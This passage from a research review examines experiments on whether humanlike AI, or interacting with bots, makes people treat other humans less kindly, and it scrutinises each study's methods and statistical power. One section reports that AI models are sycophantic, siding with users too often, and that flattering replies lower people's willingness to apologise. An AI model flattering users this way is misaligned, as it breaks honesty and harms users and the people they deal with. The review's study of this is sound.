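The smaller version also used the eight-item dehumanization scale and found a difference on the mechanistic items (3.30 against 2.52, d = 0.68) but no detectable difference on the animalistic ones. However, its article on emotional AI said that devices might soon "support us emotionally better than people around us". Participants who read it had therefore just seen people compared unfavourably with machines when they rated how warm and responsive a stranger would be.

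### A quarter for the call centre

In the fifth experiment, 331 people read about a company's new customer service voicebot. One version of the text said the bot recognised emotions and adapted its tone, and the other said it wrote summaries so customers would not have to repeat themselves. Participants rated the bot and a human operator on the slider from the gift-card study. They imagined an operator the company might randomly connect them to, so they rated someone in a specific occupation but still nobody they knew.

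People who had read about the emotional bot gave the human operator an average rating of 83.73, compared with 88.31 among the others (d = 0.23). They gave the bot an average of 38.64, compared with 28.14 among the others. The gap between human and machine was about 15 points smaller in the emotional group, and about 70% of that reduction again came from higher ratings of the machine.

Everyone then learned they would receive a 25-cent bonus, which they could donate to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% of those who had read about the emotional bot donated, compared with about 50% of those who had read about the other bot. The difference of 13 percentage points is worth taking seriously, even though the sum was small.

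Differences between the texts could also explain the result. In the version about summaries, the bot passes complex problems to "the most suitable human operator", which reminded readers that people still do the difficult work. The version about emotions did not mention a handover. Its readers may have expected the company to need fewer operators, or thought that a bot that calms angry customers would make the operators' job less stressful. Either belief could reduce donations without changing how human the operators seem.

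Another experiment in the appendix avoids this problem because the charity had nothing to do with the company. The 844 participants read about a furniture website called Mango. When the site included an AI designer, people who saw a version with a cartoon mascot, first-person language and natural conversation intended to donate less to Habitat for Humanity than those who saw a plainer version (1,318 of a possible 5,000 bonus points, compared with 1,716, a difference worth about $4). Without the AI designer, the mascot and first-person language made no detectable difference. This suggests that humanlike AI can reduce generosity beyond the workplace, but the experiment did not measure how human anyone seemed.

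### Two ratings on one slider

In both slider studies, participants rated the AI just before they rated a person, which could produce a difference that would never arise in ordinary life. In the scandal experiment, students who first rated three specific politicians favourably also rated politicians in general favourably, even though thinking about the scandal lowered the general rating when students gave it first. Bless and Schwarz conclude that people base their second answer on their first instead of thinking about the question afresh.

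Something similar may have happened with the slider. A participant who has just placed AI at 41 may want to show that humans and machines are closer than most people think. The handle starts at 50, so the participant can do this by moving it less far to the right for the next answer. A customer who talks to a chatbot and then to an employee does not rate either on a slider. Researchers could check for this effect by having some participants rate only a person, or by reversing the order of the ratings.

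The slider also combines several judgments that could change separately. A stranger might be rated lower for seeming less intelligent, less mature or more like an object. In the gift-card study, ratings of the stranger also varied more among people who had read about emotional AI (standard deviation 23.92) than among the others (17.32), so a few participants may have lowered their ratings a lot while most hardly changed theirs.

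The second and third experiments are not affected by these problems in the same way, because they measured dehumanization with separate statements about a stranger. Their differences of about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale are therefore better evidence that something changed. But ratings on that scale may partly reflect dislike, as Over's critique of dehumanization research would predict. In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) argue that people want to punish criminals harshly because they see undesirable traits in them, rather than because they deny criminals' humanness.

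Kim and McGill's check on general negativity does not remove this concern. Only their first experiment measured how positively participants felt about humans, and it did not measure dehumanization. So no experiment could test whether people seemed less human after accounting for how much participants liked them.

### Does dehumanization explain the gift cards and donations?

Kim and McGill propose that reading about emotional AI makes AI seem more human, which makes people seem less human, which in turn makes participants care less about workers. They tested this chain with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through measured intermediate steps.

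The path through both steps, from views of AI to views of people, was statistically reliable in the two slider studies but small. It accounted for 0.04 of the article's total effect of 0.51 on choice in the gift-card study, and 0.03 of 0.54 in the donation study. These figures are on the scale of logistic regression and are hard to interpret directly, but the path corresponds to roughly one percentage point of the 13-point difference in each study. The article may also have changed views of people without first changing views of AI, which this path does not count. Even so, most of the difference in behaviour remains unexplained.

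The method also cannot establish that one step causes the next. Kim and McGill randomly assigned the articles, so they can attribute the average differences in ratings and choices to the articles. But they did not randomly assign how human each participant found AI or a stranger. If some participants tended to avoid the ends of a scale, as may have happened in Pan and colleagues' survey of adolescents, their ratings of AI and of people would be linked even if views of AI had no influence on views of people.

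The first experiment also measured the supposed cause after its effect. Participants rated the robot's mind after giving their opinion of the shakes, capsules and wristbands, and having just approved of capsule housing, for example, might have changed how someone answered the later questions.

A stronger test would directly change how much humanity people see in workers. Participants could read about either an emotional AI or a plain bot, and a random half of each group could then read about a call-centre worker's family and worries. If the emotional AI reduces donations because it makes workers seem less human, the worker's story should raise donations more among people who read about the emotional AI than among those who read about the plain bot.

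### Reading about an AI and using one

Participants in these experiments watched a clip or read a description, and none of them talked to an AI. Public accounts sometimes obscure this, as when Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, introduces the research as being about what happens "when people interact with autonomous agents". The title of LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* also overstates the evidence, because participants didn't deal with a worker either. They judged hypothetical policies, chose a gift card or gave away a quarter.

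Users of a real chatbot have to judge for themselves whether it understands emotions, without a description telling them that it does. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 people that varied a chatbot's design and how sociably it talked. Users rated the most humanlike version as more "humanlike" than the least humanlike one, but its ratings for consciousness, intelligence and competence were not detectably higher. The rise in "humanlike" ratings was not statistically reliable in Egypt, India or Japan. If a friendly style does not lead users to see more of a mind in a chatbot, the process that Kim and McGill describe may not start.

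Even if the process begins, it may not change how people see other people. In Pan and colleagues' survey, adolescents who used AI more did not rate humans detectably lower, although the survey is only modest evidence about conversation with chatbots.

The effect may also fade quickly. All five studies measured it within minutes, and Kim and McGill write that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". In the inclusion/exclusion model, people form their picture of humans anew from whatever comes to mind, and an afternoon with friends will give them many human examples. Frequent AI use could keep machines in mind too, so we can't predict from the model alone what months of use would do. Kim told Dolan that it would be important to understand how the effects develop over time, and that the research does not suggest AI is inherently harmful to people's social experiences.

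No independent team appears to have published an attempt to replicate these experiments. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is mainly about robots that reduce their users to profiles, still describes dehumanization in human–robot interaction as a risk that researchers support more with conceptual arguments than with empirical evidence.

A replication would need more participants than the originals had. In the two slider studies, the p-values for the ratings of people were 0.024 and 0.036. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the articles had no effect, and researchers usually accept a result below 0.05. If the true effect on ratings of the operator is as large as Kim and McGill measured, another study with 331 people would detect it only about 55% of the time, so a single failed replication of that size would be weak evidence against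 the effect. About 300 people in each group would raise the chance of detecting it to 80%.

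## How people treat the next person after an exchange with AI

Kim and McGill's participants read about machines or watched clips of them. Other researchers had people deal with an AI, or a partner they believed was one, and then observed how they judged or treated another person. In most of these experiments, they were harsher or less cooperative than participants whose first partner had seemed human. The reason is less clear, because the researchers rarely asked what participants thought the next person could think or feel.

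### Rating a stranger's joke

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) asked people to come up with a funny caption for a photo with a chat partner. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant called Alex. Everyone actually chatted with the language model GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions for the two groups so that "Alex" would sound human. After chatting for 2.5 minutes, participants rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("exceptional").

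The two experiments had 1,261 participants. In the first, people who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower than people who thought they had worked with Alex (d = 0.24). In the second, participants rated the caption twice, once for Taylor to see and once only for the researchers. The AI group gave lower ratings both times (d = 0.24 and 0.21). Because they were harsher even when Taylor would never see the rating, less concern for Taylor's feelings can't fully explain the difference. All three differences were small.

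In the chat, people who thought they were talking to an AI had also been more demanding than the other group, by about half a standard deviation, and had treated their partner more like a tool. They expressed less positive emotion, asked their partner for more captions and wrote fewer themselves, but they were not detectably less polite. Tey and colleagues suggest that the demanding attitude carried over to Taylor.

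They also checked two other explanations. People who have just talked to an AI might suspect that Taylor is a bot too, but the two groups were equally confident that Taylor was human. The AI group might also have seen better captions and become harder to please, but 946 other people found the captions from the two groups equally funny.

Another possible explanation is that the missing apostrophe in "Im bearly full!", the caption everyone rated, looked worse to people who had just read the AI's tidy sentences. If so, participants rated Taylor's writing lower because of the contrast, without having become harsher toward people in general. GPT-4 usually writes without such mistakes, and only "Alex" had instructions to write like a human. Repeating the experiment with several captions, some of them without errors, would help test this.

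### Playing against a bot, then against a person

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied choices about money using a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, each might get $3 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector might get $4 and the other player $1. With these payoffs, a player always earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same two people play repeatedly, each also has to consider that the other may retaliate in the next round.

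The two experiments had 4,171 participants. Each played ten rounds with a partner they believed to be either a bot or a human. This partner was always a simple computer program, which followed one of four strategies:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- choose at random
- play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous choice

Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, whom the researchers described as another participant. This was true for all but about 4% of participants, who played with a program because nobody was available.

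People cooperated less with a bot than with a supposed human that followed the same strategy. Those who had played with a bot then cooperated less with a new human partner, and Harrell and Traeger report odds ratios for this second effect of 0.48 in Study 1 and 0.74 in Study 2. An odds ratio is the number by which a treatment multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If someone would cooperate 60% of the time after a human partner, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.72, or cooperating about 42% of the time.

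| | Odds ratio, Study 1 | A 60% chance becomes | Odds ratio, Study 2 | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner was a bot, not a supposed human | 0.48 | 42% | 0.74 | 53% |
| First partner played tit for tat, not at random | 3.11 | 82% | 1.93 | 74% |
| First partner always cooperated, instead of playing at random | 1.86 | 74% | 1.60 | 71% |

These percentages are for one person who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time. The difference between whole groups is usually smaller, because some people almost always cooperate and others almost always defect, whatever happened to them before.

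Study 2's estimate is more trustworthy. In Study 1, each participant's new partner came from the same experimental group, so people who had played with bots were paired with each other. If both started out less cooperative, each gave the other a reason to defect. People who had played with a bot were also more suspicious that the new partner wasn't real, which could explain why they cooperated less. In Study 2, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their group, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The effect of having played with a bot was smaller than in Study 1 but still clear.

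### Cooperative bots help

The first partner's behaviour mattered at least as much as whether participants thought it was a bot. People cooperated more with the new person if their first partner had always cooperated or had played tit for tat. Those whose first partner had always defected started out cooperating about as much as those whose partner had chosen at random, but cooperated less as the rounds went on. Harrell and Traeger did not detect any difference in this effect between participants who thought their first partner was a bot and those who thought it was human.

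A bot's strategy can therefore more than offset the drop in later cooperation that comes from playing with a bot. In Study 2, multiplying 0.74 by 1.93 gives 1.43, so someone who had played with a tit-for-tat bot would start the next game more cooperatively than someone who had played with a supposed human who chose at random. However, the benefit of tit for tat had disappeared by about the fifth round with the new person, and the benefit of constant cooperation by about the third. A supposed human who played tit for tat provided the same benefit without the drop associated with bots.

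The bots could not talk, and participants saw only a picture of a robot. Harrell and Traeger note that chatbots may have different effects, because communication is known to increase cooperation. People may also have found it harder to switch from a predictable machine to an unpredictable human than from one human to another.

### Less empathy for the bot

In Study 2, Harrell and Traeger also measured empathy, which they expected to explain the effect. Participants answered seven questions after learning whether their first partner was a bot or a human, but before playing. The questions covered empathic concern, such as how compassionate they felt toward the partner, and perspective-taking, such as whether they were trying to see the world through the partner's eyes. People expecting to play with a bot scored 0.91 points lower than those expecting a human.

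People with less empathy for their first partner also cooperated less with the second. When Harrell and Traeger controlled for empathy, the odds ratio for having played with a bot rose from 0.74 to 0.82. On the log scale their analysis uses, the effect shrank by about a third.

However, this analysis used participants' empathy for the bot, not for the person they played with next. It is unsurprising that people feel little compassion for a robot in a game about money. Participants answered the same questions about the new human partner before the second game, but the analysis did not use those answers. To show that dealing with the bot reduced empathy for people, Harrell and Traeger would have to compare those answers between the two groups. Empathy is also different from perceived mind, because someone can know that an opponent has feelings and not care about them.

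### Controlling for how people played at first

The main result has a technical problem. When Harrell and Traeger compared how people played with the new partner, they controlled for how often each participant had cooperated with the first one, because some people are more cooperative than others. But whether participants thought the first partner was a bot also affected how they behaved toward it.

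Suppose two participants each cooperated in six of the first ten rounds, one with a bot and the other with a supposed human. Most people cooperate less with bots, so the participant who played with the bot is probably the more generous person. The analysis treats the two as equally cooperative. If they then behave the same way toward a new partner, the analysis shows no effect, even though playing with the bot may have made the first participant less generous.

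In this example the analysis underestimates the harm. It also leaves out any harm from practice at defecting, because it compares people who defected equally often in the first game. But the analysis could also overestimate the harm. Some people may cooperate with a bot out of calculated self-interest rather than generosity, so six cooperative choices might be weaker evidence of character in someone who played with a bot.

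Random assignment makes this adjustment unnecessary. The bot and human groups should have been equally generous at the start, so directly comparing how often they cooperated with the new partner would show the total effect. Harrell and Traeger have published their data, so other researchers can make this comparison. Until they do, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Unfair machines and later wrongdoers

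People also treat others well by standing up for them. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less willing to punish a wrongdoer after an AI, rather than a human, has treated them unfairly. In four experiments with 2,425 people, participants first received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a human and could not object. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a human who had treated someone else unfairly.

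In the first experiment, 11.7% of people treated unfairly by an AI chose to punish the wrongdoer, compared with 18.7% of people treated unfairly by a human. In the other three experiments, the rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower after unfair treatment by an AI than by a human. Punishment was far more common in these later experiments, at 64% to 88%, probably because punishing the wrongdoer now also rewarded a player who had behaved fairly. The difference was almost the same in two of them, one run a year before ChatGPT's release and the other a year after. In the last experiment, the AI had divided time instead of money, and the choices in the second game had real consequences.

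Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to differences in blame. Participants blamed an unfair AI less than an unfair human, and those who assigned less blame had less desire to punish injustice afterwards. Longoni (2025), one of the researchers, explains in a summary, *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*, that people see AI as acting less intentionally and so as less responsible. This explanation concerns how people perceive the AI's mind. The results do not show that participants saw less agency or feeling in the wrongdoer or the victim.

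### Did the AI lower kindness, or did the human raise it?

Tey, Harrell and Zhang each compared an AI partner with a human one, but none included a group with no partner, so it is hard to tell which group changed.

Suppose people who had worked alone would have given Taylor's caption a 5. If the AI group gives it 4.5 and the human group gives it 5, the AI has made people harsher. If the AI group gives it 5 and the human group gives it 5.5, the AI has had no effect and "Alex" has made people kinder. The gap is half a point in both cases. The title of Tey and colleagues' paper assumes that the AI group changed, but their data fit either explanation.

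The human partner quite plausibly made people kinder. Alex and Taylor were supposedly both participants in the same study, so in terms of the inclusion/exclusion model, people who had just got on well with Alex had a pleasant example of the category Taylor belonged to, and the AI group did not. In the video-game experiment by Velez and colleagues, help from a partner made people more generous to a stranger only if they thought the partner was human.

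The research on unfairness has the same problem. Being cheated by a human may make people angry and keen to punish the next cheat they meet. An unfair AI may not anger them, which is different from making them indifferent. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a fair AI, as Harrell and Traeger point out, so it is unclear whether the unfairness or the AI itself made the difference.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the AI replaces. If a company replaces a friendly colleague with a chatbot, the comparison with a human is the relevant one, and workers may lose something even if the chatbot itself does no harm. But many people use chatbots for things they would otherwise do alone or with a search engine, and these experiments do not show that talking to an AI makes people harsher than talking to no one.

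### Flattery and apologies

The advice an AI gives can also affect how people treat others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users too much. They first tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

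Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

After sycophantic replies, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

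In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human. This made no detectable difference to participants' willingness to make amends. In the other experiment, a warm, humanlike style made no difference either. So the harm came from what the reply said. A friend who always takes your side would presumably have the same effect, but the models took users' sides more often than people did.

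This makes the findings quite different from those of Tey and of Harrell and Traeger, whose participants behaved differently depending on whether they thought their partner was a machine. It also makes lowered mind perception an unlikely explanation. Someone who believes they did nothing wrong has little reason to apologise, even if they clearly see that the other person is hurt. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may have led users to think less about that person's feelings. But they did not ask participants how they thought the other person felt.

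These experiments also lacked a neutral comparison, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Participants heard that they were either right or wrong, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more willing to apologise. The researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval, which makes a neutral reply hard to write. They also measured only what participants said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

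*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions after using a sycophantic AI for three weeks.

### Groups and teams

Most of the experiments so far paired one person with one partner, but at work people more often use AI while also working with colleagues. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) first tested whether an AI's wording carries over into later conversations. They had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which was instructed to suggest either warm, empathic replies or formal ones. Each participant then talked about the task face to face with an interviewer for about five minutes.

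People reused words from their own version of ChatGPT slightly more often than words from the other version. Each utterance contained an average of 3.00 words from their own version and 2.79 from the other, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The comparison is well designed because everyone had used an AI for the same task and only its style differed. But picking up words like "sorry" or "regarding" doesn't show that people became warmer or colder toward the interviewer.

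Riedl and colleagues had 20 teams of three or four people solve a puzzle over a video call. A recorded voice, introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master", sounded either human or robotic and gave either helpful or unhelpful hints. Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, although most members did not trust it or consider it part of the team.

The researchers also counted pronouns such as "we" as a sign of how united a team was. Teams seemed most united when the AI was unhelpful and had a robotic voice. When it was unhelpful but sounded human, members rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people united against an obvious outsider but found it harder to exclude an unhelpful assistant with a human voice. Jackson and colleagues similarly found that robots made other humans seem closer. However, only five teams heard each version, so one or two talkative teams could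 have produced the pattern. No team worked without an AI, and pronouns are an indirect measure of how people feel about one another.

A larger experiment on groups found no effect of the AI label. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) analysed data from 236 people who played in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Some participants knew that the fourth player was an AI, and others thought it was human. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens on average. Afterwards, participants played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed to be a member of their group, and the label made no detectable difference there either.

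This conflicts with Harrell and Traeger less than it may seem to. Players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the AI had done, and they were also playing with two other humans. The sample of 236 people, each making a single choice, was also too small to reveal a modest effect. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points, but the drop in the example from Harrell and Traeger's Study 2 was about 7 points. Still, the results suggest that an AI in a group has little immediate effect on cooperation if nobody can single it out.

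An AI can improve people's expectations of one another. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), players chose whom to trust with an investment that then tripled to 30 points. Bots based on GPT-4o returned an average of 19.1 points, and humans returned 11.4. When players did not know who was a bot, they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans. This is assimilation, and it raised players' opinion of humans because the bots were more generous. That opinion was mistaken, and players who relied on it made less profitable choices. When the researchers labelled the bots, players learned to judge the two kinds of partner separately.

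### Norm leakage

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues give the most developed habit-based explanation of these effects. They call it "norm leakage" when people pick up ways of communicating with AI and then use them with humans.

Gu and colleagues argue that politeness takes effort, which is worthwhile with people because they may resent rudeness or refuse rude requests. A chatbot answers a blunt command as readily as a courteous request, so users learn that they can leave out the greeting, the explanation and the thanks. Each quick, helpful answer reinforces this habit. It can then spread to conversations with people, especially if these resemble conversations with AI. Gu and colleagues compare this with research on other habits, which found that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. One explanation for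 such effects is that people infer their own attitudes from what they do, so someone who often gives orders may come to see that as their normal way of talking.

Gu and colleagues expect sycophancy to make the problem worse. A user whose AI never disagrees may come to expect partners who are very capable but have no wishes of their own, and may then find ordinary resistance from people annoying. Gu and colleagues also propose AI designs to prevent this.

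Norm leakage resembles Guingrich and Graziano's theory of practice, but their theory depends on users responding to the AI as if it had a mind. Gu and colleagues put more emphasis on how efficient it is to be blunt. Neither theory requires people to see less of a mind in other humans, as Kim and McGill's explanation does.

If the customer whose parcel never arrived is curt with the employee out of habit, they may still believe that the employee can be hurt, and may be embarrassed when they notice their tone. The habit should be stronger in people who use chatbots a lot, and stronger in a chat window than on the phone. If the customer is instead curt because they see less of a mind in the employee, a single description of an emotional machine might be enough to cause this, as in Kim and McGill's experiments. The customer should then also rate the employee as less able to feel, and might care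 less about the employee's working conditions even if the two never spoke.

### How well the habit explanation fits

*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested most directly whether people repeat with humans what they have just done with an AI. US supervisors worked with ChatGPT on two tasks for a toy company whose product had made children ill. Each group had to either praise ChatGPT's answers, express anger at it, tell it that it should be ashamed, or keep a neutral tone. All participants then wrote an email to a fictional subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten an important product test.

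The researchers analysed 151 emails. People who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion toward Jamie than people who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38, d roughly 0.7), and their emails seemed more hostile and disappointed. This counts against the idea that being rude to a machine relieves anger.

This experiment did include a neutral group, but Bernays and colleagues do not report that its emails differed reliably from either the blame group's or the praise group's. So blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. With fewer than 40 emails per group on average, the experiment could have detected only fairly large differences. Participants were also following instructions, and those told to shame an AI for poor work may have assumed that the researchers wanted a stern email about poor work too.

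The other experiments fit the habit explanation less well than Gu and colleagues suggest. Two and a half minutes of caption writing is too short to form a habit. More likely, people briefly adopted a demanding attitude and still had it when they read Taylor's caption. Tey and colleagues recommend testing how long the effect lasts, and suggest that a "cool down" period before important decisions about people might help. They also found that the effect did not depend on people's experience with conversational AI. This is weak evidence against norm leakage, because experienced users may have brought blunt habits into both groups. Gu and colleagues also expect politeness to decline, but people were about as polite to the AI as to "Alex".

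In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, the bot's effect remained after they controlled for how often people had defected in the first game. If that adjustment worked, repeating a practised behaviour cannot fully explain the effect. But the adjustment is questionable, for the reasons given above.

None of these results rules out norm leakage over months of daily use, which is the claim Gu and colleagues care most about. They acknowledge that most of the evidence so far concerns short-term effects, and that some users may instead learn patience from an AI that is patient with them.

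### What the researchers measured

The experiments also provide almost no evidence for or against lowered mind perception, because of what the researchers asked.

| Study | What differed between groups | How participants then treated people | Measure of mind or empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues | Partner labelled AI or human | Rated a stranger's caption | None |
| Harrell and Traeger | Partner labelled bot or human, and its strategy | Cooperated or defected | Empathy for both partners, in Study 2 |
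| Zhang and colleagues | Unfair AI or unfair human | Punished a wrongdoer or did not | None, but they measured blame |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic or critical replies | Stated willingness to make amends | None |
| Bernays and colleagues | Tone participants used with ChatGPT | Wrote to a fictional subordinate | None |
| Riedl and colleagues | The AI's style, voice and helpfulness | Chose words and topics | None |
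| Mutzner and colleagues | One group member labelled AI or human | Contributed tokens and cooperated | None |

Unlike Kim and McGill, none of these researchers measured how human the next person seemed or how much participants thought that person could feel. Participants who had just rated Taylor's caption could easily have filled in the ten-item mind attribution scale about Taylor, since it takes a minute or two.

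## What weeks of chatbot use do

Almost all the experiments described so far measured people within minutes of a single encounter with an AI, but many users talk to chatbots for months. An effect seen after one conversation might fade as the novelty wears off, or it might grow with repeated use. Several teams have now had people use chatbots for weeks, and others have surveyed the same users a year apart. They mostly studied whether chatbots make people lonely, so their results are only indirect evidence about how users see other people's minds.

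### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano, who proposed that people practise on AI what they later do with humans, ran a trial with 183 people recruited through Prolific. They randomly assigned participants to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Word games are a good comparison because players also sit alone and type, but have nobody to talk to. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

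A total of 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in how much they said their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. They also gave similar answers on an 18-item scale of social health, which includes satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging.

Replika users did score higher on one outcome, "desire to socially connect", after one week (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people, but the scale's three statements are about wanting or needing company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and a participant could have had Replika in mind. A couple of differences could also arise by chance, because the study measured five outcomes three or four times each.

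### Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano expected the effects to depend on how much mind users saw in Replika. Users rated its capacity to feel, its agency, its consciousness and how lifelike it seemed. Those who gave higher ratings also said that Replika had affected their social interactions and relationships more, for better or worse (a correlation of 0.52), though they mostly reported positive effects. By day 21, seeing Replika as humanlike correlated at 0.71 with saying that it had helped.

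People who wanted company more on the first day also tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano therefore suggest that wanting company leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, which increases its effect on their social lives. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the association between wanting company and reported impact.

This result calls for caution because users judged the impact themselves, and someone who enjoys Replika may rate everything about it favourably, including its liveliness and what it has done for their friendships. Scores on the social health scale, which doesn't mention the chatbot, were not detectably related to how humanlike users found Replika. Among the word-game players, too, those who attributed more mind to the games reported a greater impact on their social lives (a correlation of 0.33). Wordle probably did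 little for players' family relationships, so part of this correlation may reflect how people fill in surveys.

The researchers also didn't randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed. Users who saw more mind in it differed in other ways, such as having more positive attitudes toward AI, and those differences could explain what they reported. And a user who says Replika helped their marriage may mean it gave good advice, which is unrelated to how much feeling they see in their spouse.

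### The smallest effect the trial could detect

The trial found no significant effect on social health, but how reassuring that is depends on its size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two equal groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs about this many people in each:

n = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for this to happen 80% of the time.

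If all 183 people had finished and been split evenly between the two groups, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would have been d = 0.41 (the square root of 15.7/91.5). With the 155 who finished, it was about 0.45. Detecting d = 0.25 takes about 250 people per group (15.7/0.0625), or 500 in total, which is more than three times the number who finished.

The short experiments, such as the one on rating a stranger's caption, typically found effects of around 0.25. If three weeks of Replika had an effect of that size, this trial would have detected it only about a third of the time, so a null result was the most likely outcome whether or not the effect existed.

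The trial is evidence against large effects. If the two groups' averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.31 to 0.31 standard deviations, which rules out a change of half a standard deviation but not a quarter.

Adjusting for each person's first score lets a trial reach the same precision with fewer people. If first and later scores correlate at r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it by about half. Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups' scores on each survey day without this adjustment, but they have published their data, so others could make it.

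The adjustment would help less with the unstable measures of dehumanization. Based on the four-month correlations Kteily and colleagues found, a trial would need about 160 people per group instead of 250 if it used the "Ascent of Man" slider (0.60), and nearly 240 if it used ratings of human nature traits (0.24). Answers may be steadier over three weeks than over four months.

### When everyone uses a chatbot

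In a much larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. These nine combinations did not differ significantly in their effects on loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four measures.

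According to Guingrich and Graziano, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialized slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show whether it caused either change. People might have socialized less that month anyway. The similarity between the nine groups doesn't rule out an effect, since ChatGPT could have reduced socializing by the same amount in all of them.

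*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied how humanlike the AI was, which the Replika trial could not do. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experience, while the least was cold and formal. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults one of five versions to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

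The versions that sought a relationship made no detectable difference to social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness (0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is far more informative than the one from the Replika trial because it excludes all but very small differences between warm and cold versions. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues also had no group without AI. They followed another 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

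The warm versions did change what people thought of AI. On scales from 0 to 100, people who used them rated AI as seeming 11.0 points more conscious than users of the cold versions did. Their belief that AI really is conscious and can feel, for example that it is upset when insulted, was also 4.9 points stronger, though most still thought AI was not conscious.

Kim and McGill's explanation begins with this kind of rise in the mind people see in AI. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether users then saw less mind in people, but by a rough calculation, such a drop would be hard to detect. In Kim and McGill's slider studies, ratings of people were about 0.4 points lower for each additional point given to the AI. If the same ratio held here, a rise of 4.9 points for AI would go with a fall of 2 points for people. With a standard deviation of 20, that fall is d = 0.1, and a trial would need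 about 1,570 people in each group to detect it.

### Compared with carrying on as usual

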